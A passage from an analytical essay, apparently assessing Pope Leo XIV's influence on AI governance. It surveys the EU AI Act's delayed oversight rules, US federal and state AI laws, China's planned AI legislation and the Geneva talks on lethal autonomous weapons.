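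Without the delay, the Act's requirement of human oversight would have been in force for almost four weeks when Leo spoke. A benefits office in the EU now has until the end of 2027 to comply. In the meantime, the data protection rules on fully automated decisions still apply, as do the AI Act's bans on a few practices such as social scoring. But the EU legislature is having some difficulty with the Act, which it passed in 2024 and whose central part it has put off until late 2027.

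The U.S. Congress has passed no general law on AI. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws he considered too burdensome. A few months earlier, the Senate had voted 99 to 1 against stopping states from regulating AI, so his party was divided over state regulation.

The states have done more, though unevenly. Since January 2025, California has required that a licensed clinician, not software alone, make the decision when a health insurer refuses care as medically unnecessary. The stroke patient needed almost exactly this safeguard. The law also shows that regulating such a decision isn't especially hard if a legislature picks a narrow problem. Colorado passed a broader law in 2024, covering AI in jobs, loans, housing and health care, but postponed it before it could take effect.

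The November elections may change the situation in Washington, as Democrats won both houses of Congress and take control in January 2027. The law firm WilmerHale expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda, with hearings and subpoenas. The newsletter Transformer judged strong legislation much more likely than before, but any bill will need Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in both houses to override his veto. Hearings will probably come first because they need neither.

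China's government seems able to regulate companies without much difficulty. Its data protection law of 2021 already lets people refuse a decision made solely by automated means if it affects them seriously, which is close to the European rule. On 3 November 2026 its economic planning agency promised to speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, the Chinese news site ifeng reported. However, a general AI law has been in preparation for years, and the agency gave no date for it. Chinese law also restrains companies far more than it restrains the police or the army.

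Leo's phrase therefore fits Brussels and Washington fairly well, and California and Beijing less well. It fits weapons worst, because a government that wants to keep autonomous weapons out of its own army can stop buying them without having to overcome any company. The United States and Russia were trying to avoid regulation in Geneva rather than struggling to achieve it.

### What the Pope can be shown to have affected

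The clearest effect is on the Holy See's own diplomacy, where the encyclical changed what the November paper said. Leo also affected the news coverage. AsiaOne's report on the opening day, *UN-backed talks consider possible rules on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), named him and the UN Secretary-General near the top as among those who saw the issue as existential. That may have helped readers notice a conference they would otherwise have overlooked, but it is not evidence that any government changed its mind.

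Several other events came too early to be responses to the encyclical. Anthropic refused the Pentagon in February, and the EU agreed to its delay in early May. The delay also went against what Leo wants.

The Pope's influence on the 98 states is harder to judge. Six of the seven that led them have a strong Catholic tradition, but Austria and Brazil, together with Chile, had proposed negotiating a binding treaty in 2018, seven years before Leo became pope. His appeal might have led governments that already agreed with him to argue harder, but no evidence of this has come to light, such as a minister citing him or a delegation changing its instructions after 30 October.

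Popes can influence these negotiations. The Holy See was one of a small group of states that organised and led months of talks on the 2008 cluster bomb treaty. A similar effort on autonomous weapons would be a better test of its influence than a speech two weeks before a conference.

Leo has not announced one. On 2 December, eleven days after the Geneva talks ended, he received Nobel peace laureates who had been meeting on AI and peace. He encouraged them to extend their work to the responsible development and use of AI (Leo XIV, 2026, *Partecipanti al Summit dei Premi Nobel per la Pace*). He did not mention the Geneva outcome or ask them to press for a treaty, although one of the laureates he greeted, José Ramos-Horta, is the president of Timor-Leste.
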